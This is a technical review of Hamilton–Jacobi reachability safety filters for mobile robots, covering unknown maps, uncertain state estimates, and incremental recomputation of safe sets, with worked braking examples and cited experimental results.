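# Reachability safety filters when the map and the robot's state are uncertain

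## What a reachability safety filter needs to know

A safety filter is a software module between a robot's controller and its motors. It passes on commands that do not threaten safety and replaces or corrects the rest. The filter works the same way whether the controller is a path planner, a neural network or a person at a steering wheel, so engineers can change the controller without redoing the safety analysis. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues built a filter for a car-racing simulator and tested it on 83 people. Inexperienced drivers often miss the braking point before a hairpin bend and run off the track. The filter works out that point from the car's state and the driver's input, and supplies the missing braking and steering.

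Reachability safety filters take their name from Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a method from optimal control theory. Before the robot sets off, a solver computes, for every state the robot could be in, the smallest safety margin it would have from then on if it acted as well as possible under the worst conditions its surroundings could produce. If that margin is positive, the robot can avoid failure, and this is proved mathematically rather than inferred from successful tests. The proof assumes, among other things, that the obstacle locations are correct and that the robot's own state is measured exactly. Both assumptions are hard to meet outside a laboratory.

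### Why distance to an obstacle is not enough

Most navigation software considers a robot safe if its body doesn't overlap an obstacle. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that this check ignores how the situation can develop. A car speeding towards a wall may still have several metres of clear road but be unable to brake or steer in time to avoid a crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Whether a collision is inevitable depends on the robot's position, heading and speed, how it moves, and the limits of its brakes and steering. For a robot approaching a fixed obstacle, these states begin at roughly its braking distance from the obstacle. If the obstacle is moving, the relative motion also matters, so a collision can be inevitable while the robot is still far away.

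The simplest case is a robot driving straight at a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed towards it and a the hardest braking it can manage. From speed v the robot needs v²/(2a) to stop. If it brakes at once and as hard as it can, the closest it will ever come to the wall is therefore

V = d − v²/(2a).

At v = 2 m/s and a = 1 m/s², the braking distance is 2 m, so the robot is safe only when it is more than 2 m from the wall. At 3 m, V is 1 m, which is how far short of the wall the robot can stop. At 1.5 m, V is −0.5 m and the robot will hit the wall, even though the floor in front of it is empty.

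Under a rule such as "brake at half a metre", the robot would still hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s. A fixed braking distance of two metres would prevent the collision at 2 m/s, but it would also keep a robot moving at 0.5 m/s two metres from every wall, although it needs only 12.5 cm to stop.

### The value function and the safe set

For other robots the same idea needs more general terms. Write x for the state, u for the control and w for the disturbance, which stands for wind, modelling error or the actions of another vehicle. The designer does not know w in advance, only the range it lies in. The robot moves according to

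ẋ = f(x, u, w),

which says that the state, the control and the disturbance together fix how the state changes.

The failure set contains the states the robot must never reach. A failure function l describes this set, with l(x) ≤ 0 inside it and l(x) > 0 outside. Usually l is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, positive in free space and negative inside the obstacle. For the braking robot, the state is the pair (d, v), and l is d.

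The value function V extends l into the future. Take one run of the robot from time t to a final time T and note the smallest l along the way. Because this is a minimum over time, a single touch marks the whole run as a failure, even if the robot moves clear again. Then let the control make that minimum as large as possible and the disturbance make it as small as possible:

V(x, t) = inf_w sup_u min_{t ≤ τ ≤ T} l(x(τ)).

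V is the closest approach to failure under the best control and the worst disturbance. In this game, as Paudel and Borquez (2026) specify in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, the disturbance may respond to the control applied so far but cannot anticipate future control. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, so the resulting margin is cautious.

The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, which some papers call the backward reachable set. From these states, the worst disturbance can force a failure. All other states form the safe set. Derajić also counts states with V = 0 as safe, but this report counts a state as safe only if V > 0. A braking robot with V = 0 stops just as it touches the wall, and touching counts as failure.

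V depends on how far ahead the calculation looks, but in avoidance problems it often stops changing beyond a certain point, because any robot that can escape has had time to do so. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) found that V settled when the calculation looked half a second ahead for a simulated blimp among spherical obstacles, and one second ahead for a small wheeled robot. Filters generally use this settled function, V(x), which does not depend on time.

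### The equation, and the filter built on it

Searching through all possible controls and disturbances is hopeless, but V also solves a partial differential equation, the HJ variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The quantity H, called the Hamiltonian, is

H(x, ∇V) = max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w).

The gradient ∇V holds the sensitivity of V to each component of the state. Multiplied by the motion f, it gives the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. H is then the best rate the control can secure against the worst disturbance. The condition at time T is easy to read: with no time left, the future margin is the present one. The inequality itself requires two terms to be non-negative and at least one of them to be zero. Since l − V cannot be negative, the future margin is never better than the present one. Where V is strictly smaller than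 l, the closest approach still lies ahead, and the other term must vanish: V stays constant along the run when both sides play optimally. (V often has kinks where no gradient exists, and mathematicians then use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution.)

The braking formula satisfies this equation. V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and falls by v/a for each extra metre per second of speed. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at a rate u between −a and a, so V changes at the rate −v − (v/a)u. The maximum of this rate is zero, reached under full braking, u = −a. The equation's other term, l − V, is the braking distance v²/(2a), which is never negative. The smaller of the two terms is therefore zero, as required.

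The solution also supplies the evasive manoeuvre. The optimal safe control is the one that attains the maximum in H:

uₛ(x) = arg max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w).

It raises V as fast as possible, or lets it fall as slowly as possible, whatever the disturbance does. For the braking robot it is full braking. The least-restrictive filter combines this control with the controller's own command:

- if V(x) > 0, apply the controller's command;
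- otherwise, apply uₛ(x).

Inside the safe set, the controller may do anything, including drive at the wall. Suppose the robot is 5 m away and its planner holds the speed at 2 m/s. V starts at 3 m, falls by 2 m every second and reaches zero after 1.5 s, when the robot is 2 m from the wall. The filter intervenes only at that point, braking fully for the next two seconds.

This leaves no margin for software delay. A filter that checks V ten times a second can intervene up to 0.2 m too late at this speed, in which case the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Borquez and colleagues saw the same effect in the blimp simulation, where the finite grid and time step let the blimp cut slightly into obstacles, so on the wheeled robot they switched at a threshold above zero. The interventions are also abrupt, because the safe control is usually at the motors' limit. Oh and colleagues designed their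 racing filter largely to avoid such last-moment overrides, which drivers can find confusing.

A gentler variant, also from Borquez and colleagues, lets V decrease only at a limited rate:

∇V · f(x, u, w) ≥ −γV(x) for the worst disturbance w.

The closer V is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and the constant γ sets how strict this limit is. With γ = 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s must start to brake 4 m from the wall. If it is still moving at that speed, it must brake at half strength at 3 m and at full strength at 2 m. Control barrier functions (CBFs), the main alternative to reachability in this field, must satisfy a condition of the same form, but an engineer designs them or a network learns them. A valid CBF is hard to find for a nonlinear robot with limited motors, whereas the reachability calculation produces V from the robot's model. Where V is differentiable, some admissible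 control satisfies the condition for any γ ≥ 0.

### What the computation costs

Few robots are simple enough for V to have a formula, so the standard solver computes it on a grid over the state space. It sets V equal to l at every grid point and works backwards in time. In Derajić's description, each step adds the time step multiplied by H to the stored value, then replaces the result with l wherever it exceeds l. The solver repeats this until the values converge.

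The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and so do memory and computing time. With 100 points per variable, the braking robot needs ten thousand points, a robot with three variables needs a million, and one with six needs a trillion. Borquez and colleagues used about 5.1 million points for the wheeled robot, which has three state variables (two for position and one for heading). For the blimp, which has four, they had to space the points more coarsely and used about 5.6 million. Derajić says that even small problems take seconds to minutes to compute and puts the practical limit at five or six variables, fewer than the thirteen in a common quadrotor model.

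In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that computes V from a state and a time. They trained it without solved examples, by reducing how much its output violated the variational inequality at randomly drawn states. They applied it to problems with nine and ten state variables.

Later neural solvers handle more variables. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers a 13-variable quadrotor and a 40-variable test system, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports benchmarks with up to 80 variables. But prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult, as Bansal and Tomlin conceded. On a two-vehicle problem with three variables, where they could check the answer, their network put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Even an error this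 small matters because, in a state wrongly marked safe, the filter does not intervene while a crash becomes unavoidable. To address this, *ConDR* (2026) trains the network towards an overestimate of the backward reachable tube, so that errors fall more often on the cautious side.

Even with a perfect solver, each solution applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. As Jang and Xiao (2026) observe in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, a mobile robot needs a new solution when the obstacles change, and finding one takes too much computation during operation, although a solver that starts from the previous solution can save much of the work.

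### What the guarantee takes as given

The guarantee rests on three inputs: the failure set, the true state, and a model of the dynamics with a bound on the disturbance.

The failure set enters the calculation at the start, through l. If the wall is half a metre closer than the map shows, every value of V is half a metre too high. For a robot moving at 2 m/s that is 2.3 m from the wall according to the map, the computed V is 0.3 m but the true V is −0.2 m. An obstacle missing from the map has no effect on V, so the filter will let the robot drive into it. Missing obstacles are normal when a robot explores a building with a camera or a laser scanner, because these sensors have a limited range and cannot detect obstacles round corners.

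The filter should evaluate V at the robot's true state, but a real robot has only an estimate computed from noisy measurements. A filter that treats this estimate as the truth is called certainty-equivalent. If the braking robot measures its speed as 2 m/s but is doing 2.2 m/s, it needs 2.42 m to stop instead of 2 m, so a speed 10% higher requires 21% more distance. Paudel and Borquez give two reasons why the certainty-equivalent filter is unsound. The true state may already lie inside the backward reachable tube when the filter engages. The error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may fail to cover it later. The designer can't simply add the error to w, because a disturbance pushes the robot itself, while an estimation error moves only the point at which the filter looks up V. It is still common to assume that the state is known. Borquez and colleagues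 did so in their hardware tests, where the robot estimated its pose from an inertial sensor, an optical floor sensor and wheel encoders.

The dynamics model covers the function f, the motor limits and the range of the disturbance w. Suppose a slippery floor can reduce the robot's braking deceleration of 1 m/s² by up to 0.2 m/s². In the worst case, the robot brakes at 0.8 m/s², and the safe distance at 2 m/s grows from 2 m to 2.5 m. If the floor is more slippery than that, the guarantee no longer holds. HJ reachability can account for this kind of uncertainty because the disturbance is a player in the game that defines V. That game doesn't include errors in the map or the state estimate, which the rest of this report covers.

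Four approaches relax the assumptions about the map and the state, and each leaves a question open. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, treat all space the sensors have not yet seen as an obstacle and enlarge the safe set as the robot explores. It is still uncertain whether the space marked as free really is free. Other methods assume a fixed bound on the estimation error and tighten the safety condition to match, but they must still establish where the bound comes from and how much it restricts the robot's movement. Paudel and Borquez compute the safe set over belief states, each made up of an estimate and its uncertainty, and limit the probability of failure at each instant. The probability of failure over a whole run remains to be determined. *One Filter to Deploy Them All*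 (2024) trains a value network that takes the robot's recent observations as input, so it adapts to new surroundings without a new computation, but it is unclear what can replace the proof when the network is wrong.

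## Treating everything not yet seen as an obstacle

When a robot enters an unfamiliar building, its map is mostly blank. The reachability calculation needs a value of the failure function l at every point, so the designer has to decide how to treat the blank parts. If the designer treats them as free space, the computed safe set will include states from which the robot can no longer avoid an obstacle it has not yet detected. Bajcsy and colleagues treat them as obstacles until a sensor shows that they are empty. This rule is older than their 2019 framework, and both planners and filters use it.

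### Why a guarantee needs the rule

Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) prove in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* that no method can guarantee safety without treating everything not yet seen as an obstacle. They study policies, which are rules that choose the robot's next action from everything it has sensed so far. They call a policy safe if its actions cannot cause a collision in any environment that fits the sensor readings. Suppose a policy brings the robot into a state from which it cannot avoid leaving the space it has observed. The readings fit an environment in which everything unobserved is solid, and the robot would crash there, so the policy was not safe.

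It makes no difference how unlikely that environment is. Janson and colleagues describe a robot that crosses open ground at top speed, too fast to stop within its sensing radius. Nothing is in its way and it arrives unharmed, but they still call the choice inherently unsafe because the robot had no way of checking that its path was clear. With a braking deceleration of 1 m/s² and a sensor range of 3 m, a robot moving at 3 m/s needs 4.5 m to stop. If an obstacle appeared at the limit of its range, the robot would hit it at 1.7 m/s even under full braking.

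Knowledge about the unseen parts can still be useful. Janson and colleagues' own planner uses guesses about them to pick a promising direction, but relies only on observed free space to decide whether an action is safe. A wrong guess can slow the robot down but cannot cause a collision. Their proof depends on requiring a collision probability of exactly zero. An engineer who would accept one collision in a million runs can rely on most corridors being empty.

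### Plans that can always end safely

The rule grew out of work on inevitable collision states, which Fraichard and Asama (2004) defined in *Inevitable collision states*. They applied the idea to a robot with limited sensors in a partly known environment, looking for motions that would always leave the robot able to avoid any unexpected obstacle.

In the same year Schouwenaars, How and Feron published *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, about an aircraft that can detect obstacles only within a limited radius. A receding-horizon planner computes a path for the next few seconds, follows the first part of it and then computes a new one. In their simulation the detection radius was 30 m and the aircraft could not fly slower than 2 m/s. It flew into a dead end too narrow to turn round in and crashed after 17 seconds. When they required every path to end in a circle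 that the aircraft could fly indefinitely inside the detected area, it stayed out of the dead end and reached its goal in 33 seconds.

The requirement also ensures that the planner always has a path to fall back on. If it finds nothing better at the next step, the aircraft can fly the rest of the old path and then circle, provided that wind has not pushed it off course. A vehicle that can stop can do that instead of circling.

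### The 2019 framework

Circling and stopping are manoeuvres a designer picks in advance. Bajcsy and colleagues instead used the value function, which accounts for every manoeuvre the robot can perform and for the worst disturbance.

At time t the sensor finds a region F_t to be free. Known free space is everything found to be free so far:

M_t = ⋃_{0 ≤ τ ≤ t} F_τ,

where F_0 is a region around the starting point that has to be free to begin with. The failure set is the complement of M_t. It contains the obstacles that the sensor has detected and all the space that it has not yet covered, and the calculation makes no distinction between them. The failure function l_t is the signed distance to the edge of M_t, positive inside, and from it the solver computes a value function V_t in the usual way. The least-restrictive filter then passes on the planner's command while V_t(x) > 0 and applies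 the optimal safe control otherwise.

The solver computes a new value function from the current map at regular intervals. The filter keeps using the old one until the new one is ready.

The proof that the robot never collides is an induction over these updates. Known free space contains no obstacles, so a robot that stays inside it cannot hit one. Between two updates, the filter keeps the robot in the current safe set, which lies within known free space. An update can only add free space, so the edge can only move outwards and l_t cannot fall at any point. V_t depends on the smallest value of l_t along a run, so it cannot fall either. Every state that was safe before the update is therefore still safe after it, including the robot's current state, and the same reasoning covers the next interval.

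A late update to the safe set therefore leaves the robot less room than it could have, but puts it in no more danger. The designer can choose any update interval, although a slow solver makes the filter interfere more often.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The world is static. A place that was free when the sensor covered it must still be free when the robot gets there.
- Perception is perfect within the sensor's range. Errors in one direction would do little harm, since free space marked as an obstacle only costs the robot some room. An obstacle marked as free becomes part of M_t and stays there, because the union never removes anything.
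- The robot's state is known exactly. The mapping software needs it as well as the filter, to put each sensor reading in the right place.
- The robot starts in a free region, in a state from which it can remain there. Bajcsy and colleagues give the example of a robot that is at rest and not touching anything.
- The dynamics model, the disturbance bound and the solver are accurate, as for any reachability filter.

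They left sensor noise, faulty perception and moving obstacles to future work.

### How sensing range limits speed

Under this rule, the braking robot has to treat the limit of its sensing range as a wall. If the sensor reaches R metres, this wall is always R metres ahead on an open floor, so V = R − v²/(2a). The robot is safe only while V is positive, which means

v < √(2aR).

With R = 3 m and a = 1 m/s², the limit is about 2.45 m/s, even if the floor is empty for a hundred metres. The limit grows with the square root of the range, so a robot needs four times the range, 12 m, to go twice as fast. Anything that blocks the view shortens the range and lowers the limit, which is 1.4 m/s at a corner that hides everything more than 1 m ahead. Slow updates also lower the speed the robot can sustain. If the map and the safe set change only once a second, the robot uses up some of its known space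 between updates and can sustain no more than about 1.65 m/s without an intervention.

Many planners stay well below the limit. Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *FASTER*, attribute this to the usual way of applying the rule, in which the whole path must lie in known free space and end at a standstill. The final braking then also slows the earlier part of the path. Their planner, built mainly for small drones, computes a long path towards the goal that may run through unknown space, and a stopping path that branches off it and ends at rest in known free space. The drone follows the long path to the branching point, then takes the stopping path unless the planner has found a new pair of paths. In cluttered, unmapped surroundings, the drone reached 7.8 m/s, about twice the speed of earlier methods.

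The drone still commits only to motion within known free space, so *FASTER* follows the rule and some speed limit of this kind still applies. But *FASTER* removes the planner's unnecessary caution. A least-restrictive filter has the same advantage, since the planner may aim at unknown space as long as an escape remains.

### Field of view, a doorway and a TurtleBot

The shape of the sensed region matters as well as its range. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a small car whose goal lay beyond an unknown obstacle. They gave it either a LiDAR (a laser scanner) that covered a full circle with a radius of 3 m, or a camera with a range of 20 m and a 60° field of view. With each sensor and each of two planners, the car reached the goal without a collision, but the filter intervened more often with the camera.

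In open space that camera covers at least six times as much floor as the LiDAR, but its view is a wedge only about 1.15 m wide at a distance of 1 m. The LiDAR maps the space on both sides of the car, while the camera leaves that space unknown unless it has pointed there before. A path that bends sharply round an obstacle therefore soon leaves the camera's wedge, and the filter has to intervene.

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the filter with a planner that used a neural network to choose the robot's next state from a camera image. In a simulation based on scans of Stanford buildings, the robot had to go down a narrow hallway and through a door. Near the door, most of the camera's view was blocked. Without the filter, the robot kept going and hit the door. With the filter, it turned in place until the camera had covered more of the surroundings, then went through. Bajcsy and colleagues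 describe the turn as a way to explore, although the filter's control law contains no reward for exploring. It selects the control that raises V_t fastest, which in this doorway also brought new space into view.

Bajcsy and colleagues ran the hardware test on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, with a stereo camera and the same planner. The robot had to round a corner in a cluttered indoor space. Without the filter it hit a chair, and with the filter it avoided the chair and reached the goal. However, the researchers had mapped the space beforehand because live mapping was slow and inaccurate. During the run they revealed only the part of this map within the camera's current field of view. The test therefore covered unseen space on a real robot, but not the errors and delays of a map built while driving.

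Srirangam, Jung and colleagues (2026) have since applied the rule to a live map in *SCRAMPPI*. Their wheeled robot mapped a 12 × 12 m area with its LiDAR as it drove and treated unknown space as occupied. The planner also had to keep a hiding place within 1.6 seconds' reach at every step. The robot reached its goal in all 20 runs without an alarm and reached a hiding place in time in all 20 runs with an alarm. This is good evidence that the rule is practical with live mapping, but the runs did not test the 2019 guarantee. Srirangam and colleagues solve a different reachability problem and expressly do not claim that the guarantee holds for it. They also point out that an old solution stays valid during an update only if space confirmed as free stays marked as free.

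### Can the robot get stuck?

Critics of such cautious rules object that the robot may freeze. At the start of a run nearly everything counts as an obstacle, and Bajcsy and colleagues admit that the safe set can then be rather conservative. They reply that new readings, and any other information about the obstacles, can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it.

This is true under their assumptions, but a set that never shrinks may also stay the same size. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocked the camera's view and the sensor added nothing to the map. The safe set stayed as it was, and the filter steered the car back from its boundary. If the planner kept repeating its command there, the filter could overrule it indefinitely, and the robot might never reach its goal even though the proof rules out collisions. Schouwenaars and colleagues had met the same problem. When they made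 the dead end wide enough to turn in, their aircraft flew in and circled there safely without completing its mission. They left it to higher-level software to find a way out.

How often a robot gets stuck depends on the sensor and the surroundings. In simulations by Srirangam and colleagues, the robot reached its goal on all 100 cluttered maps when unknown space was counted as occupied. But they had discarded maps without a collision-free route, and the sensor had a range of 20 m in every direction, so a robot with a narrow camera would probably do worse. In a static world, a stuck robot loses nothing by waiting, and a planner that turns the camera or tries another route will often free it.

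### Why moving obstacles break the reply

The safe set is guaranteed not to shrink only if free space stays free. Where people or vehicles move, a place that was empty ten seconds ago may be occupied now, so the robot can't assume that every place it has ever found free is still free. The induction then fails at the update, because a state that was safe before the update may be unsafe after it.

*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) works out how much can still be guaranteed when the only assumption is that moving objects have a known top speed. An object could be just outside the robot's view, so the model treats every point on the edge of the view as a disc that grows at this speed. The edge is enough because an object from further away has to cross it first. The region that is certain to be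 free shrinks and eventually vanishes, so no path is certain to avoid a collision for ever, and every state in this model is an inevitable collision state.

Suppose that people near the braking robot walk at up to 1.5 m/s and that its sensor reaches 3 m. Braking from speed v takes v/a seconds, during which someone beyond the sensor's range could come 1.5v/a metres closer. To stop before they meet, the robot needs

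v²/(2a) + 1.5v/a < 3 m.

Its speed limit falls from 2.45 to about 1.37 m/s. Even then, the person could walk into the robot after it has stopped.

Bouraine and colleagues therefore settle for what they call passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. The robot may enter only states from which it can brake to a halt before anything could reach it. They prove that their navigation method can always follow this rule, because at each step the robot can still finish the braking manoeuvre from the previous step. If every moving object followed the same rule, there would be no collisions, but an object that doesn't, such as a lorry, could still hit the stopped robot. Stronger guarantees exist, but they need assumptions that Bouraine and colleagues consider questionable, such as that the robot is several times faster than anything around it.

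Freezing also becomes a more serious problem. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues report that the set of inevitable collision states is often so large in a crowd that the robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot proceed if that probability is low enough. This abandons the zero-probability standard that Janson and colleagues' proof relies on.

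Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, keep a strict constraint but apply it over a limited time. They do not assume that the safe region grows, since new obstacles or blocked views may invalidate space that previously counted as safe. At each step, their filter simulates several fallback manoeuvres a short way into the future and discards those that would leave the currently safe region. It selects one of the remaining manoeuvres and changes the controller's command as little as that manoeuvre's safety constraint allows. They ran the filter on a rover among pedestrians and on a quadrotor among virtual moving obstacles. The filter's guarantee depends on the current readings, and the next reading may leave no manoeuvre that passes the test.

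## Recomputing the safe set as the sensors reveal more

The 2019 framework must compute a new value function every time the map grows. Bajcsy and colleagues found that a standard solver took an average of 45.7 seconds to do this for a simulated car with three state variables and a camera. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the car could have covered the 6.5 m from its starting point to its goal seven times before the first update arrived. The delay is safe in a static world, but the filter would hold the car within 1.5 m of its starting point until the update arrived.

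The solver spends most of those 45.7 seconds repeating earlier work, because a new sensor reading usually changes only a small part of the map. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore start each computation from the previous solution and update only the part of the grid where the solution can change.

### Starting from the previous solution

Where a standard solver starts from l, a warm start uses a better first guess. Let V_old be the last finished value function and M_old the known free space from which the solver computed it. M_t and l_t are the current known free space and failure function. The starting function k is

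- k(x) = l_t(x) where x lies in M_t but not in M_old, that is, in newly free space;
- k(x) = V_old(x) everywhere else.

From there, the solver updates the values using the usual variational inequality, with l_t as the failure function. Most of the old values need little correction because they already account for the robot's dynamics.

Without the reset to l_t in newly free space, the safe set may not grow at all. Suppose the braking robot cannot reverse and is moving at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from the edge of known free space. It would stop 0.5 m beyond the edge, so V_old is −0.5 m. The sensor then reveals another 3 m of free space beyond the edge, which raises the correct value to 2.5 m. If the solver started from V_old everywhere, it would leave this state at −0.5 m, because the old braking formula still satisfies the equation. With the reset, the solver initially gives the stopping point a value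 of 2.5 m, its distance from the new edge, and then carries that value back to the state where braking began.

Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, studied warm starts in general, without this reset. They warn that a solver that starts below the correct value can get stuck below it, although they had to look hard for examples. Even a starting function made of randomly placed circles led to the correct answer. A warm start does not always save time. When they shrank the failure set, as exploration does, in a problem with two state variables, the solver took 9.3 seconds from the old solution and 6.0 seconds from l. When they increased the disturbance instead, the warm start was faster, taking 7.7 seconds rather than 21.4.

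### Why the result never overstates safety

Bajcsy and colleagues prove that a warm-started value function is nowhere higher than the one a full solve would produce. Compare the two computations when both look T seconds ahead:

V_full(x) = inf_w sup_u min{ min_{0 ≤ τ < T} l_t(x(τ)), l_t(x(T)) }

V_warm(x) = inf_w sup_u min{ min_{0 ≤ τ < T} l_t(x(τ)), k(x(T)) }

The two expressions differ only in the last term, where the warm start has k instead of l_t. If k ≤ l_t everywhere, then for any control and any disturbance, the quantity in the second pair of braces is at most that in the first. Choosing the best control and the worst disturbance preserves the inequality, so V_warm ≤ V_full. This holds for every T and therefore for the settled functions. So the full solve would mark as safe every state that the warm start marks as safe.

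It remains to check that k ≤ l_t. In newly free space the two are equal. Elsewhere k is V_old, and the inequality takes two steps:

V_old ≤ l_old ≤ l_t.

The first step holds for any finished solution, but the second holds only while known free space grows. In their proof, Bajcsy and colleagues justify V_old ≤ l_t by the old solution's convergence, which gives only the first step. The second follows from their definition of M_t as a union, which never loses a point.

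The condition fails if the robot discovers an obstacle in space it had counted as free. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s with 4.5 m of free space ahead, and the edge of that space moves 3 m closer. V_old is 2.5 m, but l_t is only 1.5 m and the correct value is −0.5 m. New instructions can have the same effect. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a vision-language model turns a person's remarks into extra constraints while the robot is running.

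Herbert and colleagues prove that the converged result is again conservative if the solver first lowers k to l_t wherever k is higher. When the failure set has only grown, the result is exact, because the old values lie above the correct ones and fall until they reach them. But the proof covers only the converged result, and before the computation converges, the robot may be relying on a safe set that is too large.

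### Which safe set to use in the meantime

While the map grows, the filter can keep using V_old during the computation, because V_old confines the robot to M_old, which is still free.

The filter should not switch to the new function before it has converged. In newly free space the computation starts from l_t, which ignores speed. A state half a metre from the new edge at 2 m/s starts with a value of 0.5 m, although the robot needs 2 m to stop. The proof above only partly addresses this problem, because a computation that covers the next T seconds guarantees safety for at most T seconds.

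Starting from V_old everywhere avoids this problem. Herbert and colleagues show that, when the failure set shrinks, every intermediate result from this starting point lies between the old value and the correct one, so the filter could use any of them. The drawback is that the safe set may stop growing too early, as it did for the robot that could not reverse.

### Updating only the cells that can change

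A warm start alone still updates the entire grid. The local algorithm of Bajcsy and colleagues keeps a queue of the cells that need attention:

1. Put all newly free cells in the queue, together with their neighbours.
2. Give the cells in the queue their warm-start values.
3. Advance the computation by one small time step for these cells only.
4. Remove the cells whose values did not change.
5. Add the neighbours of the cells that remain, and go back to step 3 until the queue is empty.

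The solver estimates the gradient ∇V from the differences in value between neighbouring cells. A change in one cell's value therefore changes the gradients around it, which may alter the neighbouring values at the next step. The update spreads outwards from the newly free space and stops where the old values are still correct.

Bajcsy and colleagues timed the three methods on the simulated car, with both sensors and with two planners. One planner sampled random paths and the other fitted smooth curves called splines. The average times per update were:

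| Sensor and planner | Full solve | Warm start | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, sampling | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Camera, spline | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s |
| LiDAR, sampling | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |
| LiDAR, spline | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s |

The local updates were between 19 and 77 times faster than a full solve. With the camera, most of the speedup came from the queue rather than the warm start. Local updates wrongly excluded at most about 0.5% of the states from the safe set, and warm starts on the full grid at most 1.1%. Bajcsy and colleagues do not report how many states the updates wrongly included. By the lemma, an exact solver makes no such errors, but a real solver needs a tolerance to decide when a value has stopped changing. If it drops a cell whose value is still falling slowly, that value stays too high, and the state can be wrongly included in the safe set.

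These times are now mainly of historical interest because the code ran in MATLAB on a desktop computer without parallel processing. The researchers thought parallel processing could have made it about a hundred times faster.

The queue starts with only newly free cells, so if an obstacle appeared in known free space, its cells would never enter the queue and would keep their old values.

### Patching near the boundary

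A method called HJ-PATCH also works through a changing list of cells, but it removes unsafe states instead of adding safe ones. Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, designed it for value functions that are nearly right, such as a neural network's approximation or a plain signed distance. What the filter most needs from such a function is the correct boundary between safe and unsafe states, so HJ-PATCH starts with the cells whose values are close to zero. At each step it replaces the value h of every listed cell with

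h + Δ · min{0, H},

where Δ is the time step and H the Hamiltonian computed from h. If the robot has a control that keeps h from falling, H is at least zero and the value stays as it is. Otherwise the value falls. The algorithm keeps the cells whose values fell, adds their neighbours, discards any that are no longer near the boundary, and repeats.

Tonkens and colleagues prove that if HJ-PATCH converges, it returns the largest subset of the original safe set in which the robot can remain forever. It can only lower the values, so it never adds a state to the safe set. It can therefore repair a set that is too large, but cannot expand one to include a newly discovered corridor.

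Tonkens and colleagues tested patching on a quadrotor model with four state variables. With a learned barrier function, 66% of the simulated runs became unsafe. Patching reduced this to 4.4%, and a warm-started computation on the full grid reduced it to 2.0%. Patching needed about a thirteenth as many cell updates as the full-grid computation, and a hundredth as many in a test with six variables. In the six-variable test, which used a conventional controller, patching reduced the share of unsafe runs from 57% to 0.7%, while 16% were still unsafe with the full-grid computation. Tonkens and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to coarse grids, because the guarantee holds at the grid points but not necessarily between them. On a two-variable problem with a fine grid, none of the 100 test runs failed after patching.

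In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) ran the method while a simulated wheeled robot was driving. The robot had four state variables and detected obstacles with a short-range LiDAR. Its filter ran 50 times a second, while the value function updated in parallel one to three times a second. HJ-PATCH on an ordinary processor avoided a collision in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, the logs recorded a delay in passing new values to the filter. Recomputing from scratch was too slow, and the robot collided.

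For this use, the researchers added the step missing from the 2019 queue. When a new obstacle appears, the algorithm lowers the affected values to the new failure function and adds the cells along the new boundary to its list. Each further iteration reduces the number of states wrongly marked as safe, but the robot may already be in one of them.

To enlarge a safe set, the same group uses refineCBF, which Tonkens and Herbert (2022) introduced in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. It applies warm-started updates to the whole grid, so values can rise as well as fall. In the 2026 simulations, refineCBF needed a graphics processor to update fast enough for the wheeled robot. On a quadcopter, it added newly seen free space to the safe set, and the quadcopter found a way over an obstacle that had hidden its goal.

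### Solving for many situations in advance

If the designer knows what may change, the solver can cover the possible changes before the robot sets off. The braking formula already does this for the brakes:

V(d, v, a) = d − v²/(2a).

At 2.2 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the value is 0.2 m if the robot can brake at 1 m/s². If the floor turns slippery and only 0.8 m/s² is available, the robot puts the new number into the formula and gets −0.3 m, without having to solve anything again.

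In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) extend this to systems without a formula. They treat each parameter β as a state variable that never changes (β̇ = 0) and solve the enlarged problem with DeepReach, the neural solver of Bansal and Tomlin. Parameters can describe the motor limits, the disturbance or the failure set, for example the radius of an obstacle. A grid could not hold many extra variables, but DeepReach solved a three-vehicle problem with nine state variables and three parameters. For two vehicles with three state variables and one parameter, training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than without the parameter.

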